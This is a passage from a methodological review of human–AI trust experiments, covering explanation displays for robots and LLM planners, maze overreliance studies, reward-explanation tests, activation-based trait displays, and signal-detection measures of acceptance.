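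With the robot that was always right, explanations had no significant effect on any measure. Within each group, the percentage of advice followed equaled the percentage of right decisions, as it must under the formulas when r is 1. Both were 93.4% with the verdict alone, for example, and 87.8% with the confidence figure. If Wang and colleagues had tested only this robot, they would have concluded that explanations make no difference.

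The trust ratings are harder to interpret. When the robots gave only a verdict, participants rated the perfect one 6.39 and the faulty one 4.31, reflecting the difference in reliability. When the robots also gave a confidence figure, the ratings were 6.18 and 6.15. The explanation had removed the difference, although the faulty robot was still wrong in one building out of six. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because it had become more useful. This is reasonable, since a robot that reports when it is uncertain deserves more trust than one that does not, and participants who saw the faulty robot's confidence figure succeeded in about as many missions as those with the perfect robot. But a questionnaire about "the robot's ability" does not separate the quality of its verdicts from the usefulness of its warnings.

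People may also have rated the robot by their own success. Gurney and colleagues found that, among participants who had the same kind of explanation and followed the robot equally often, each additional right decision out of 24 went with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale. The robot's behaviour was scripted, so the difference in results came from the participants' own choices. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that an explanation can raise trust simply by helping people make more right decisions. Too few participants completed the ratings of the robot's ability for a useful analysis.

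Some features of the experiment make the benefit less certain. Wang and colleagues first tested the verdict alone and the two-sensor display, then added the two successful explanations in a later round once they saw that the two-sensor display had failed. The most important comparisons are therefore between people recruited at different times. The new displays also omitted a recommendation about protective gear, so they differed in more than the added information. All 18 participants excluded for incomplete data had received explanations. If those who left had found the task confusing, the remaining participants would look better than the original groups.

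The task also had a safe option. A participant who always put on the gear would have survived every building without judging the robot, but would have lost about a minute each time. Mission success therefore partly measures caution. In an experiment on plans, rejecting every route can be a similar safe option if there is no penalty for it.

### A verdict that came before the decision

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. A classical planner, a program that searches an explicit model of the task, supplied only correct plans. The other three planners used GPT-4o, an older LLM, and each supplied one correct and one incorrect plan. One showed only the plan, another added explanations, and the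 third let participants choose a step from which the LLM would rewrite the plan.

Participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly when they saw the LLM's plan alone, and 1.76 when it came with an explanation. Trust did not differ significantly. The order of events makes the higher score weaker evidence that explanations help.

| Stage | LLM's plan alone | LLM's plan with explanation |
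|---|---|---|
| Before the verdict | Rate trust, then accept or reject the plan | Rate trust |
| Verdict | "This plan is wrong!" | The same verdict, with the reason, such as a ball the robot fails to move |
| After the verdict | Rate trust again | Rate trust again, and accept or reject the plan |

Before deciding, participants in the explanation condition were told whether the plan was right. Anyone who believed this verdict could score 2 out of 2 without looking at the plan, so the higher score does not show that explanations help people judge plans. Surprisingly, participants still got 12% of these decisions wrong, perhaps because they overlooked the verdict or did not believe it.

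The explanations also have no close counterpart in practice, because the researchers wrote them by hand, knowing which plans were wrong and why. An agent that could reliably detect that its plan leaves a ball in the wrong room should correct the plan instead of proposing it with a warning.

The timing weakens the finding on trust less, because everyone gave the second rating after the verdict. But that rating compares the effect of a verdict alone with that of a verdict plus a reason, so it does not measure how a reason affects trust before people know the outcome. Both versions of the LLM planner had also failed on one plan out of two. A clearer account of these failures gives people little reason to trust the planner more, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have revealed its limitations.

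Participants also scored 1.76 with the classical planner, where they decided before the verdict, as they did with the LLM's plan alone. However, a participant who accepted everything would have scored 2 with the classical planner and 1 with the LLM, so the higher score does not show that people judged the correct planner's work more carefully. Their score of 1.52 with the LLM is more informative because it shows that many of them could find errors without help. Participants who had the LLM rewrite its plan scored lowest, at 1.38, although the difference was not significant. The team suspects that they assumed the planner would correct itself and looked less closely at the new version.

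### When participants should answer

The experimenter could fix this design by removing the verdict from the explanation and having everyone decide at the same point. Participants would see the plan, with or without a reason such as "The robot collects balls 2 and 3 together because both are in room 3." They would accept or reject the plan, rate their trust and only then learn whether the plan was right.

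Experimenters sometimes also ask for a judgment before showing the explanation, to see who changes their mind and in which direction. This extra question can itself affect people by making them think about the problem. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used this effect deliberately in *To Trust or to Think*. Their experiment, with 199 participants, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they follow an AI's advice. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes these designs as all giving people explanatory information while withholding the AI's recommendation. The designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that cognitive forcing also made people follow less of the correct advice.

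If only the explanation group gives a judgment before seeing the agent's proposal, the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of having thought first. Asking every group for this judgment makes the comparison fair, but the result then applies to people who have already formed an opinion, whereas most users of a planning agent see its proposal straight away.

The experimenter also has to decide when participants learn the outcome. In the reconnaissance task, they found out as soon as they entered the building, so they could learn how reliable the robot was. In the maze experiments, they received feedback during practice but not during the test, because the team did not want participants' opinion of the AI to change during the test. Feedback is necessary for studying how trust adapts to performance. Without it, each decision depends less on earlier outcomes,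 so the explanation's effect is easier to see.

### Whether participants can check the plan

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the advice. They list 29 comparisons from earlier research. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in all five comparisons where the explanation made the answer checkable, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's advice and confidence worked as well without the explanation.

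A maze shows what they mean by checkable. If an AI only says that a maze has a way through, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If it also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations in the list instead showed which features had influenced the AI, such as words in a review. A reader can find those words plausible and still not know whether the AI's verdict is right.

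The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published, and they did so themselves. Judging how checkable each explanation is before running the experiment would be a stronger test. They also limit their argument to single decisions, where they consider it more important for an explanation to be checkable than faithful. An unfaithful explanation fails someone who wants to know a robot's priorities, even if it helps with today's route.

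Plans are unusual because people can partly check them without an explanation. A person can go through the gripper plan step by step, checking that the robot is in the right room and has a free hand, and then compare the balls' final positions with the goal. This shows whether the plan works, but not whether a better one exists. Fok and Weld describe the task of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that drawing the path to the recommended exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three would. Contrastive explanations make this kind of comparison with one alternative at a time.

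Checking an explanation can also confirm an answer without being able to refute it. If a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but there may still be another way out. Similarly, finding a mistake in an agent's reason for a plan does not show that the plan is bad.

### Mazes of three sizes

In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested when people check an AI system's answers. They assume that people weigh the effort of solving the problem or verifying the answer against the risk of trusting a wrong answer. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it saves enough effort.

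Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real. The simulated AI named an exit, and for some participants it also highlighted a path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. A person who guesses among four exits agrees with a wrong answer only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a yes-or-no question, which makes real overreliance easier to detect.

| What the team varied | Participants | Effect on overreliance |
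|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or exit only, in mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares | 340 | The path reduced it only in the largest mazes |
| Highlighted path or the same path in words ("left, up, right") | 340, half of them from the first study | Higher with words, in medium and large mazes |
| More obvious errors, in large mazes | 286, of whom 31 were new | None when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
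| A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

An explanation that marks the path through a maze saves little effort when the maze is small, but in a large maze following the line is far easier than searching for the exit. An experimenter who had used only small mazes would have found no effect and might have concluded that people ignore explanations.

The written directions described the same path as the highlighting, but people who received them relied on wrong answers about as often as people who received no explanation. Many agents explain their plans in text, so this suggests that showing a route on a map may help more than adding another paragraph about it. The people who saw the coloured paths never overrelied on the system, but there were only 15 of them, and each saw about three wrong answers. Their results show that people reject an answer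 when the display makes the error obvious, but a real system can rarely mark its own errors this way.

In the fifth study, 76 people chose between higher pay without an explanation and lower pay with one. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, which fits the idea that people value explanations for the effort they save. The bonus had an effect, so researchers should also consider the stakes when they design a study. In their study of LLM agents, He and colleagues chose six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, but people may be less careful with a payment in a simulated environment than with their own money.

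In the maze experiments, the explanation was a highlighted path, which is itself a plan, and the group without an explanation saw only a destination. The results therefore show that seeing a plan can help people catch errors, but not that giving reasons for a plan they can already see does so.

Harder tasks do not always make explanations more useful. *You can only verify when you know the answer* (2024) reports an experiment with 200 people in which feature-based explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions. The benefit disappeared for harder decisions, and explanations may have increased overreliance for the hardest ones. The results probably differ from those with the mazes because the explanations were different. People can check a highlighted path even if they could not have found it themselves, while a list of influential features helps mainly those who already have a good idea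 of the answer.

Leaving part of the work to people may also help. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, aided by suggested solutions. Partial explanations reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. Fok and Weld likewise expect that highlighting 90% of a maze's path could be enough to make checking worthwhile.

A pilot study can show how hard a set of plans is to judge before the experiment starts. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes to six people without any AI. They discarded small mazes that anyone got wrong, and medium and large ones that everyone got right. For the flooded building, the experimenter could show pilot participants the map and the routes without reasons, and record how often and how quickly they recognise the bad routes. If nearly everyone recognises them at a glance, adding reasons can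 do little to improve their decisions. If participants do no better than guessing even with unlimited time, the map probably lacks the facts they need, and the experimenter has to decide whether to add those facts to the map or to the explanation.

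## Measuring how well people judge the system's goals and internal states

A person can reject a route into a flooded corridor without knowing the robot's goals. But someone who knows those goals can also predict what the robot will propose next and notice when its goals don't match the mission. To measure how well people know the goals, the experimenter has to know them too.

### Finding a ground truth

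People's judgments of a system that learned from experience are harder to score than their judgments of a robot with explicit weights in its program. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play a simple strategy game. They had set the points for each event, so they knew the official goal. But the agent chose its moves using learned forecasts of its future score, which often included heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. The penalties were left over from training, when the agent sometimes attacked friendly forts at random. After training, it seemed to attack them only when it had no other option.

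A participant could correctly describe the agent's goal by saying that it was trying to get points, or its forecasts by saying that it overestimated the danger to its friends. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which of these internal states participants should describe.

The experimenter has to build a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the LLM's internal state, because none of the model's billions of numbers alone represents the importance of speed.

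| Proxy for an LLM agent's priorities | How to obtain it | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the agent to rank speed above searching rooms | The agent may not follow them |
| Self-report | Ask the agent what its priorities are | The answer is only more generated text |
| Choices | Offer the agent many pairs of routes and calculate which weights fit its choices best | The weights may change with the wording or the situation |
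| Activations | Measure patterns in the numbers the network computes while it processes text | The pattern may reflect something related, such as tone |

Instructing the agent and then observing its choices works well. For example, the experimenter could tell the agent to give speed 70% of the weight and then offer it 200 pairs of routes. If its choices fit a weight between 60% and 80%, the estimate is precise enough to mark "speed" as correct and "battery" as incorrect when participants are asked which matters more to the agent. If no set of weights fits the choices, a question about weights has no right answer, and participants can only be scored on how well they predict what the agent does.

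### Four ways to ask about goals

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) uses four kinds of test to compare ways of explaining a robot's value function. Participants describe the goals in their own words, choose and weight the features that matter, pick the better of two behaviours, or demonstrate the best behaviour themselves.

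A free description needs a scoring rubric, and the score for picking behaviours can simply be the share of right answers. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give formulas for the other two. For the features, they list every pairwise comparison, such as "speed matters more than battery", and calculate

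ranking score = comparisons in both the person's list and the true list / comparisons in either list

For the demonstration, R is the value of a behaviour under the robot's true weights, and

demonstration score = 1 − (R(best) − R(person's)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

Suppose the robot in the flooded building is choosing between four routes, and it gives speed 50% of the weight, rooms searched 30% and battery saved 20% (all figures are invented).

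| Route | Speed | Rooms searched | Battery saved | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lobby | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Through the canteen | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Through the library | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Through the basement | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.2 |

The robot will propose the library. One participant has learned the weights perfectly but assumes a robot that ranks speed first always takes the fastest route.

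| Test | The participant's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free description | "It wants speed, then rooms, then battery, so it takes the fastest route." | 3 out of 4: one point for each goal, none for explaining that the robot trades them off |
| Choosing and weighting features | Speed 50%, rooms 30%, battery 20% | Ranking score of 1, and no error in the weights |
| Picking the better behaviour | The faster route in each of the six possible pairs | 3 out of 6 |
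| Demonstrating the best behaviour | The lobby | 1 − (6.3 − 5.0) / (6.3 − 3.2) = 0.58 |

This participant can state the weights exactly but predicts the robot's choices no better than chance. The demonstration score of 0.58 is barely above the 0.56 that picking one of the four routes at random would earn on average. The ranking score also has a high baseline, since a random order of three goals averages 0.4, whereas random guesses average 0 on Kendall's rank correlation, the score used in the scout experiment. Experimenters should therefore calculate what guessing would earn on their own set of routes before interpreting a score.

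Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people may find it hard to work out the best behaviour from a list of numerical weights, particularly a long one. Conversely, people who have watched a robot for a while may predict its behaviour well without being able to put numbers on its weights. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, gave participants four measures of how closely a person's value function matches a robot's. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, found two components, one for features and their weights and one for behaviour. An experiment that tests only one of these can miss an effect on the other.

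### Comparing kinds of reward explanation

In their 2022 experiments, Sanneman and Shah varied the type of explanation and the number of features in the value function. People understood value functions with more features less well and reported a higher workload. Giving them the weights directly worked well at every level of complexity, but workload was higher when people received full or nearly full information.

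The next best approach was abstraction, which means grouping related features. A robot might give one weight for "danger" instead of separate weights for water, rubble and smoke. When there were many features, abstractions were associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants. A designer might therefore give exact weights for three features but group the features when there are twelve.

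People who have just read the weights can repeat them in a test about weights, and the same problem arises with the scouts' full explanations. Tests of behaviour are therefore a more demanding check of what people learn from direct information.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah later used both the ranking and demonstration tests. In the first of two tasks, each square of a 5 × 5 grid had a value, and participants were asked to draw the path that collected the most value. The explanations were maps that merged the squares into between one and eight regions. Some maps followed the true values closely, while others hid them by grouping squares by row or column. The researchers measured the lost information as distortion, the average squared error in predicting each square's value from its region. In the second task, the values belonged to colours, and participants collected coloured samples along a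 path. Each analysis used data from 45 people.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between distortion and each score. A value near −1 means scores fell steadily as explanations became less accurate.

| Task | Ranking score | Demonstration score |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with random values | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Grid with values that fall with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Colours with gradually changing values | −0.47 | Not significant |
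| Colours with values that change in steps | −0.40 | Not significant |

In the colour task, accurate explanations improved scores on the ranking test but had no detectable effect on the demonstration test. Using only one of the tests would therefore have changed the conclusion about whether explanations improve understanding. The researchers suggest two reasons for the lack of effect on the demonstration test. Some people found the best path by luck even with a useless explanation, which left little room for a good one to help. Participants also had to apply what they had learned from the colour chart to a separate grid. In the first task, the explanation appeared on the same grid where they drew their paths, so they could follow the high-value squares without remembering or translating anything. High demonstration scores in that task may reflect how easy the map was to read more than how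 well people understood the system.

### Teaching people with examples

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, wanted passengers to be able to anticipate a self-driving car, for example to expect it to brake and merge behind another car if it puts safety above speed. In their simulation, the car's value function combined five quantities: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. They taught participants this function through examples of the car's driving in traffic situations that a program chose, without showing them the weights on the five quantities.

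The program modelled how a viewer learns. It started with many possible sets of weights w and updated the probability of each with

P(w | examples) ∝ P(w) × P(example 1 | w) × P(example 2 | w) × …

It then picked the examples that would make the true weights most probable. A perfect viewer would rule out any weights that would have produced a slightly different path, so a single example was enough. Real viewers miss such small differences, so the team also tried five models of a less exact viewer, who might, for example, keep any weights that would have produced a similar-looking path. With these models, the program chose more examples.

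For the test, participants saw six new traffic situations with four possible paths in each. They chose the path that best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each situation was the confidence rating if the choice was right, or the negative of that rating if it was wrong. Of 191 people, 161 passed an attention check.

People learned significantly better from the best of the five models than from the perfect-observer model (P = 0.025). That P value overstates the evidence, because the team selected the model after seeing that it had done best. People did not learn significantly better from it than from random traffic situations (P = 0.23). The number of examples made no difference (r = 0.03).

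The key factor was whether people had seen both things the car might do. Those who had seen it merge only in front of other cars tended to think it always would. They did worse on situations where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. When the team added examples of the missing strategies, its best version did outperform the random situations, but only just (P = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

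The same could happen with explanations of plans. If every route in the first half of an experiment is the fastest and is explained with "speed has priority", participants may learn the rule that misled the invented participant. Including a few proposals like the library route, where the lower-ranked goals together outweigh speed, would show them that the robot makes trade-offs.

Huang's score rewards people for knowing when they are guessing, but it mixes this ability with accuracy. Someone who gets all six situations right with a confidence of 2 averages 2 points. Someone who gets five right with a confidence of 7 every time averages 4.7, despite knowing less. Reporting accuracy and confidence separately avoids this problem.

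### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson and colleagues asked the same people for both a description and predictions. Their 124 participants, who had not studied AI, watched the trained agent make 14 decisions about which of four objects on a map to attack. One group saw only the game. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the map that most affected the agent's forecasts. A third saw bars showing the points the agent expected from each type of event. The fourth saw both the saliency maps and the bars.

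Participants predicted each attack and gave their reasons before they saw the agent's choice and their group's explanation. They therefore had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions, as a user has to when an agent proposes its next plan. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions on four basic concepts worth 25% each, with small additions and deductions.

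The group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw none (F(1,59) = 8.369, P = 0.005), but its predictions were not consistently better. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group improved over the session. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both explanations tried to consider all the information they had seen. The group with both explanations also accounted for 17 of the 27 times that participants ran out of time.

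The better descriptions may partly repeat what was on the screen. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars, which the tutorial introduced as the AI's prediction of its future score. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, also noticed that the agent predicted penalties without good reason. Nobody had told them about this flaw, so they must have inferred it from the display. A rubric can give one score for repeating the explanation and another for going beyond it.

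The number of options also affects what a prediction test can detect. With four objects, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and on the most counter-intuitive decisions no group did better than that. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) reanalysed these data alongside a game with 144 possible actions, where a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. With so many options, nearly everyone would fail an all-or-nothing test. An experimenter could give partial credit for near misses, for instance by using the robot's own values, as the demonstration score does. LLM agents can propose an almost unlimited number of plans, so a test with a short list of alternatives is usually more practical.

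### Showing a chatbot's activations

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether people judge an LLM better when they see measurements of its activations. The study measured six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. These traits are dispositions rather than plans, so the display showed how flattering or cold the chatbot was inclined to be, but not its goals or the steps it would take. The experiment is one of the few that compare people's judgments with an LLM's internal state instead of its text.

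The team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 with published weights, because it needed access to the activations. To find the pattern for empathy, it had the model answer 40 questions under instructions to be empathetic and again under instructions to be detached, using five pairs of instructions. Another LLM discarded answers that didn't fit. The difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers is a list of numbers v, which represents the direction of empathy. If a is the list of activations at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model replies, the trait score is

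s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where a · v multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of v. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If v is (4, 3) and a is (3, 1), then s is (12 + 3) / (16 + 9) = 0.6, which is on the empathetic side. If a were (−2, 1), s would be −0.2. The team then divided each score by the most extreme one from simulated conversations, so that the results ran from −1 to 1 for every trait.

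### How well the trait scores measure the model

To validate the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write instructions that called for each trait at ten levels of strength. The scores rose almost linearly with the level for all six traits (R² ≥ 0.90). Three people rated 60 of the instructions, and their ratings differed from the intended level by an average of 0.99 points on a ten-point scale.

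This is good evidence that the scores follow the instructions the model receives, although the team chose the network layer that gave the best fit on the same data. It is weaker evidence about conversations, where the instructions stay the same and only the messages change. In simulated chats with an ordinary assistant, a message designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but one designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. A user watching the display for growing sycophancy might have seen little change.

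The scores also sometimes contradicted what people read. One participant asked for advice about making friends, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating. The chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues treat this as the participant's error, since the text can conceal a model's disposition. But the score could be wrong, or the "empathy" measured in the activations could differ from what a person asking for help means by the word. Having independent readers rate the conversations would help settle this. If they agreed with the participant, people using the display would be learning to predict a number rather than the chatbot's behaviour.

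### What the displays changed

The experiment had 246 participants, who each completed two sessions with different chatbots. One was an assistant and the other was a bold character willing to play any role. No one saw the chatbot's trait scores in the first session. In the second, participants were randomly assigned to see no scores again (81 people), a static chart of the scores that the chatbot's instructions produced (85), or a live chart that changed after every message (80). The live chart also showed how a trait had changed over time and marked the largest change.

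In each session, participants read the chatbot's instructions and rated the six traits they expected. They chatted for ten minutes, then rated the traits again. The measure of error was

error = √(sum of (rating − trait score)² / 6)

The main comparison used the average score over the whole conversation. The table shows Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' average errors divided by the standard deviation, so a negative value means the first group named was more accurate.

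| Ratings and the scores they were compared with | Either display against none | Live against static |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, with the initial scores | −0.49 (P < 0.001) | Same chart at this point |
| After the chat, with the average scores | −0.36 (P = 0.008) | −0.32 (P = 0.037) |
| After the chat, with the final scores | −0.35 (P = 0.009) | Not significant |
| After the chat, with the initial scores | −0.34 (P = 0.013) | Not significant |

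The largest effect is the least informative, because participants could see the chart of initial scores next to the form on which they estimated them. The team describes this comparison mainly as a check that people understood the chart. The later effects are modest, and the benefit appeared mainly in conversations with the role-playing character, whose scores changed more.

Karny and colleagues argue that people cannot have copied the main answer from the screen, because they had to combine what they had seen over the whole conversation. This means they could not have copied a single reading, but they could still have watched a needle for ten minutes and estimated its average, which takes attention but no insight into why the chatbot behaves as it does. One participant did more, noting which questions made the scores change most and lowering their empathy rating from +0.4 to −0.4, close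 to the chatbot's average of −0.46. The experimenters could test whether people can use such knowledge by removing the display and asking how a new message would change the chatbot's behaviour.

People may also make smaller errors after seeing a display because they have learned how to use the scale. In the first session, the average error was between about 0.6 and 0.7. If most scores were about 0.4 in size, a participant who left every slider at zero would have had an error of only about 0.4. People who have seen the display know that moderate values are common, so they may choose less extreme ratings without knowing any better which traits are strong. Researchers could check for this by counting how often people put a trait on the correct side of zero or rank the traits correctly.

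Talking to the chatbot didn't help people without a display judge its disposition. In the first session, their average error against the initial scores rose during the chat from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Either the conversations misled people, or they revealed something that the scores didn't capture.

People who never saw a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, rating it 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale after the study than before it (P = 0.046). Those who saw one reported no such increase. Karny and colleagues suggest that the displays tempered overconfidence. That is plausible, but testing it requires comparing the changes between groups directly, because a significant change in one group and none in the others does not establish that the groups differed.

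### Writing questions that test understanding

Where an explanation states the tested answer, the experimenter should add questions that memory alone can't answer. For the robot that proposed the library, a set of questions could be:

| Question | What a right answer requires |
|---|---|
| "Which goal does the robot rank first?" | Remembering a sentence such as "speed has priority" |
| "Which of these routes will it propose in a different building?" | Applying the weights to new facts |
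| "Would it still choose the library if someone had already searched the rooms there?" | Knowing which facts the choice depends on |

The answer to the last question is no, because with no rooms left to search, the value of the library route falls from 6.3 to 4.2 and the canteen becomes the best choice. A participant who believed that the robot always takes the fastest route would also answer no, but would name the lobby. Asking for the new route as well as a yes or no therefore detects this mistaken belief.

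Asking people about a system's goals can also teach them to look for those goals. Participants in the scout experiment were asked for the robots' weights after every second round, Anderson's participants explained every prediction, and Karny's were told to form a mental model of the chatbot. Ordinary users get no such reminders. People who know that another question about goals is coming will look for goals, and may find them even in a display that gives no reasons. The difference between the groups would then be smaller than in normal use, but it could also be larger if the questions prompt people to read an explanation they would otherwise have skipped.

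To test whether repeated questions create the benefit seen from explanations, the experimenter can question half of each group throughout the session and the other half only at the end. If explanations improve the final answers equally in both halves, the repeated questions did not create the benefit. If there are too few participants to split, asking only at the end is closer to ordinary use, though it cannot show when people learned something.

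Experimenters need to measure confidence separately from accuracy, because an explanation can make people feel that they understand a system without improving their predictions. Participants can state the probability that each prediction is right, and the experimenter can compare the average with the share that were right. Suppose people who see only the robot's routes average 50% confidence and get 45% right, while people who also see its reasons average 80% confidence and get 55% right. Seeing the reasons improved accuracy by 10 percentage points but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 5 points to 25. If the experimenter had measured only confidence, the reasons would have appeared to improve understanding by 30 points instead of 10.

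## Measuring trust and whether it is deserved

A person who understands the robot's goals still has to decide whether to act on its next proposal. Experimenters can measure trust by asking people how much they trust the robot or by recording which proposals they accept. To tell whether the trust is deserved, experimenters also need to compare these measurements with the quality of the proposals.

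### What trust questionnaires measure

The most common questionnaire in this research has 12 statements, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for studies of automation. People rate statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive" from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the scores of those five and average all 12, which treats distrust as a lack of trust.

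Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people. Each person watched a video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and one of the two systems failed badly. The failing chatbot stated, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Trust scores were much higher for the systems that worked, and this difference accounted for 45% of the variation in scores. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale running from one to the other. The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, well short of −1. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two scores. If a display showed that the robot's routes rest on good data but its battery forecasts do not, people might become both more confident in the robot and more wary of it, and an average of all 12 statements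 could hide both changes.

Trust ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people's trust ratings correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

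A trust rating may even be the result of accepting advice rather than the cause. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI-generated answers against a document. Adding an LLM's explanation to the document raised both acceptance of the answers and trust in the AI. But people did not trust the explanation itself any more than the document. The paper suggests that people may have trusted the AI more because accepting more of its answers led them to conclude that it was accurate.

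An explanation usually leaves the robot's proposals unchanged. When it does, a higher average trust rating is an improvement only if people trusted the robot too little before. Equal ratings can also indicate a problem. In the scout experiment, trust did not differ significantly between groups, although the scouts in one group had learned much less about their mission.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat logs show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide, so records from real products don't solve the problem of measuring trust. An experimenter who has a ground truth can do better by counting how often users' trust is deserved.

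### Three ways to count acceptance

Let r again be the share of proposals that are good, and a and b the shares of good and bad ones that people accept. A third measure of acceptance, false trust, is the share of accepted proposals that are bad:

false trust = (1 − r)b / (ra + (1 − r)b)

False trust, the share of accepted proposals that are bad, is easy to confuse with b, the share of bad proposals that people accept. Suppose people accept 80% of good routes and 40% of bad ones. If half the routes are good, false trust is 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%. If nine in ten are good, false trust is 0.04 / 0.76, or 5%, although people are no better at spotting bad routes. Readers therefore can't directly compare false-trust figures from experiments in which the system's error rates differ.

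False trust also doesn't count good proposals that people reject. Someone who accepts one good route and rejects everything else has a false trust of zero, even though they are of little use as a supervisor.

### Sensitivity and bias

An explanation can change a and b because it helps people tell good proposals from bad, or because it makes them more willing to accept any proposal. Signal detection theory separates these effects. It assumes that a person forms an impression of each proposal's quality and accepts the proposal if that impression is above some threshold. Good proposals make a better impression on average, but the impressions of good and bad proposals overlap, like two bell curves of equal width.

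Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(a) − z(b)

c = −½ [z(a) + z(b)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(30%) is −0.52. A person who cannot tell good from bad has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the person tends to accept, and a positive c means the person tends to reject.

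In this invented example, three groups judge routes through the flooded building, half of them good.

| Display | Good routes accepted | Bad routes accepted | Right decisions | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route only | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Route with an empty reason | 90% | 60% | 65% | 40% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Route with a useful reason | 85% | 15% | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 |

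For the route alone, d′ is 0.52 − (−0.52), or 1.05 when calculated from the unrounded values. The empty reason lowers the threshold but barely changes sensitivity. An experimenter who looked only at good routes would see acceptance rise from 70% to 90% and call the empty reason a success. The useful reason doubles sensitivity and leaves the threshold unchanged.

A lower threshold for accepting an AI's advice can be justified. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows that taking more of the advice improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can do harm when the person is more accurate. Sensitivity is useful in either case.

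The formulas fail when someone accepts all the good proposals or none of the bad ones, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of proposals. A person who accepts all four good routes and none of the four bad ones then has acceptance rates of 4.5 / 5, or 90%, for the good routes and 0.5 / 5, or 10%, for the bad ones. The highest possible score with four routes of each kind is therefore 2.56.

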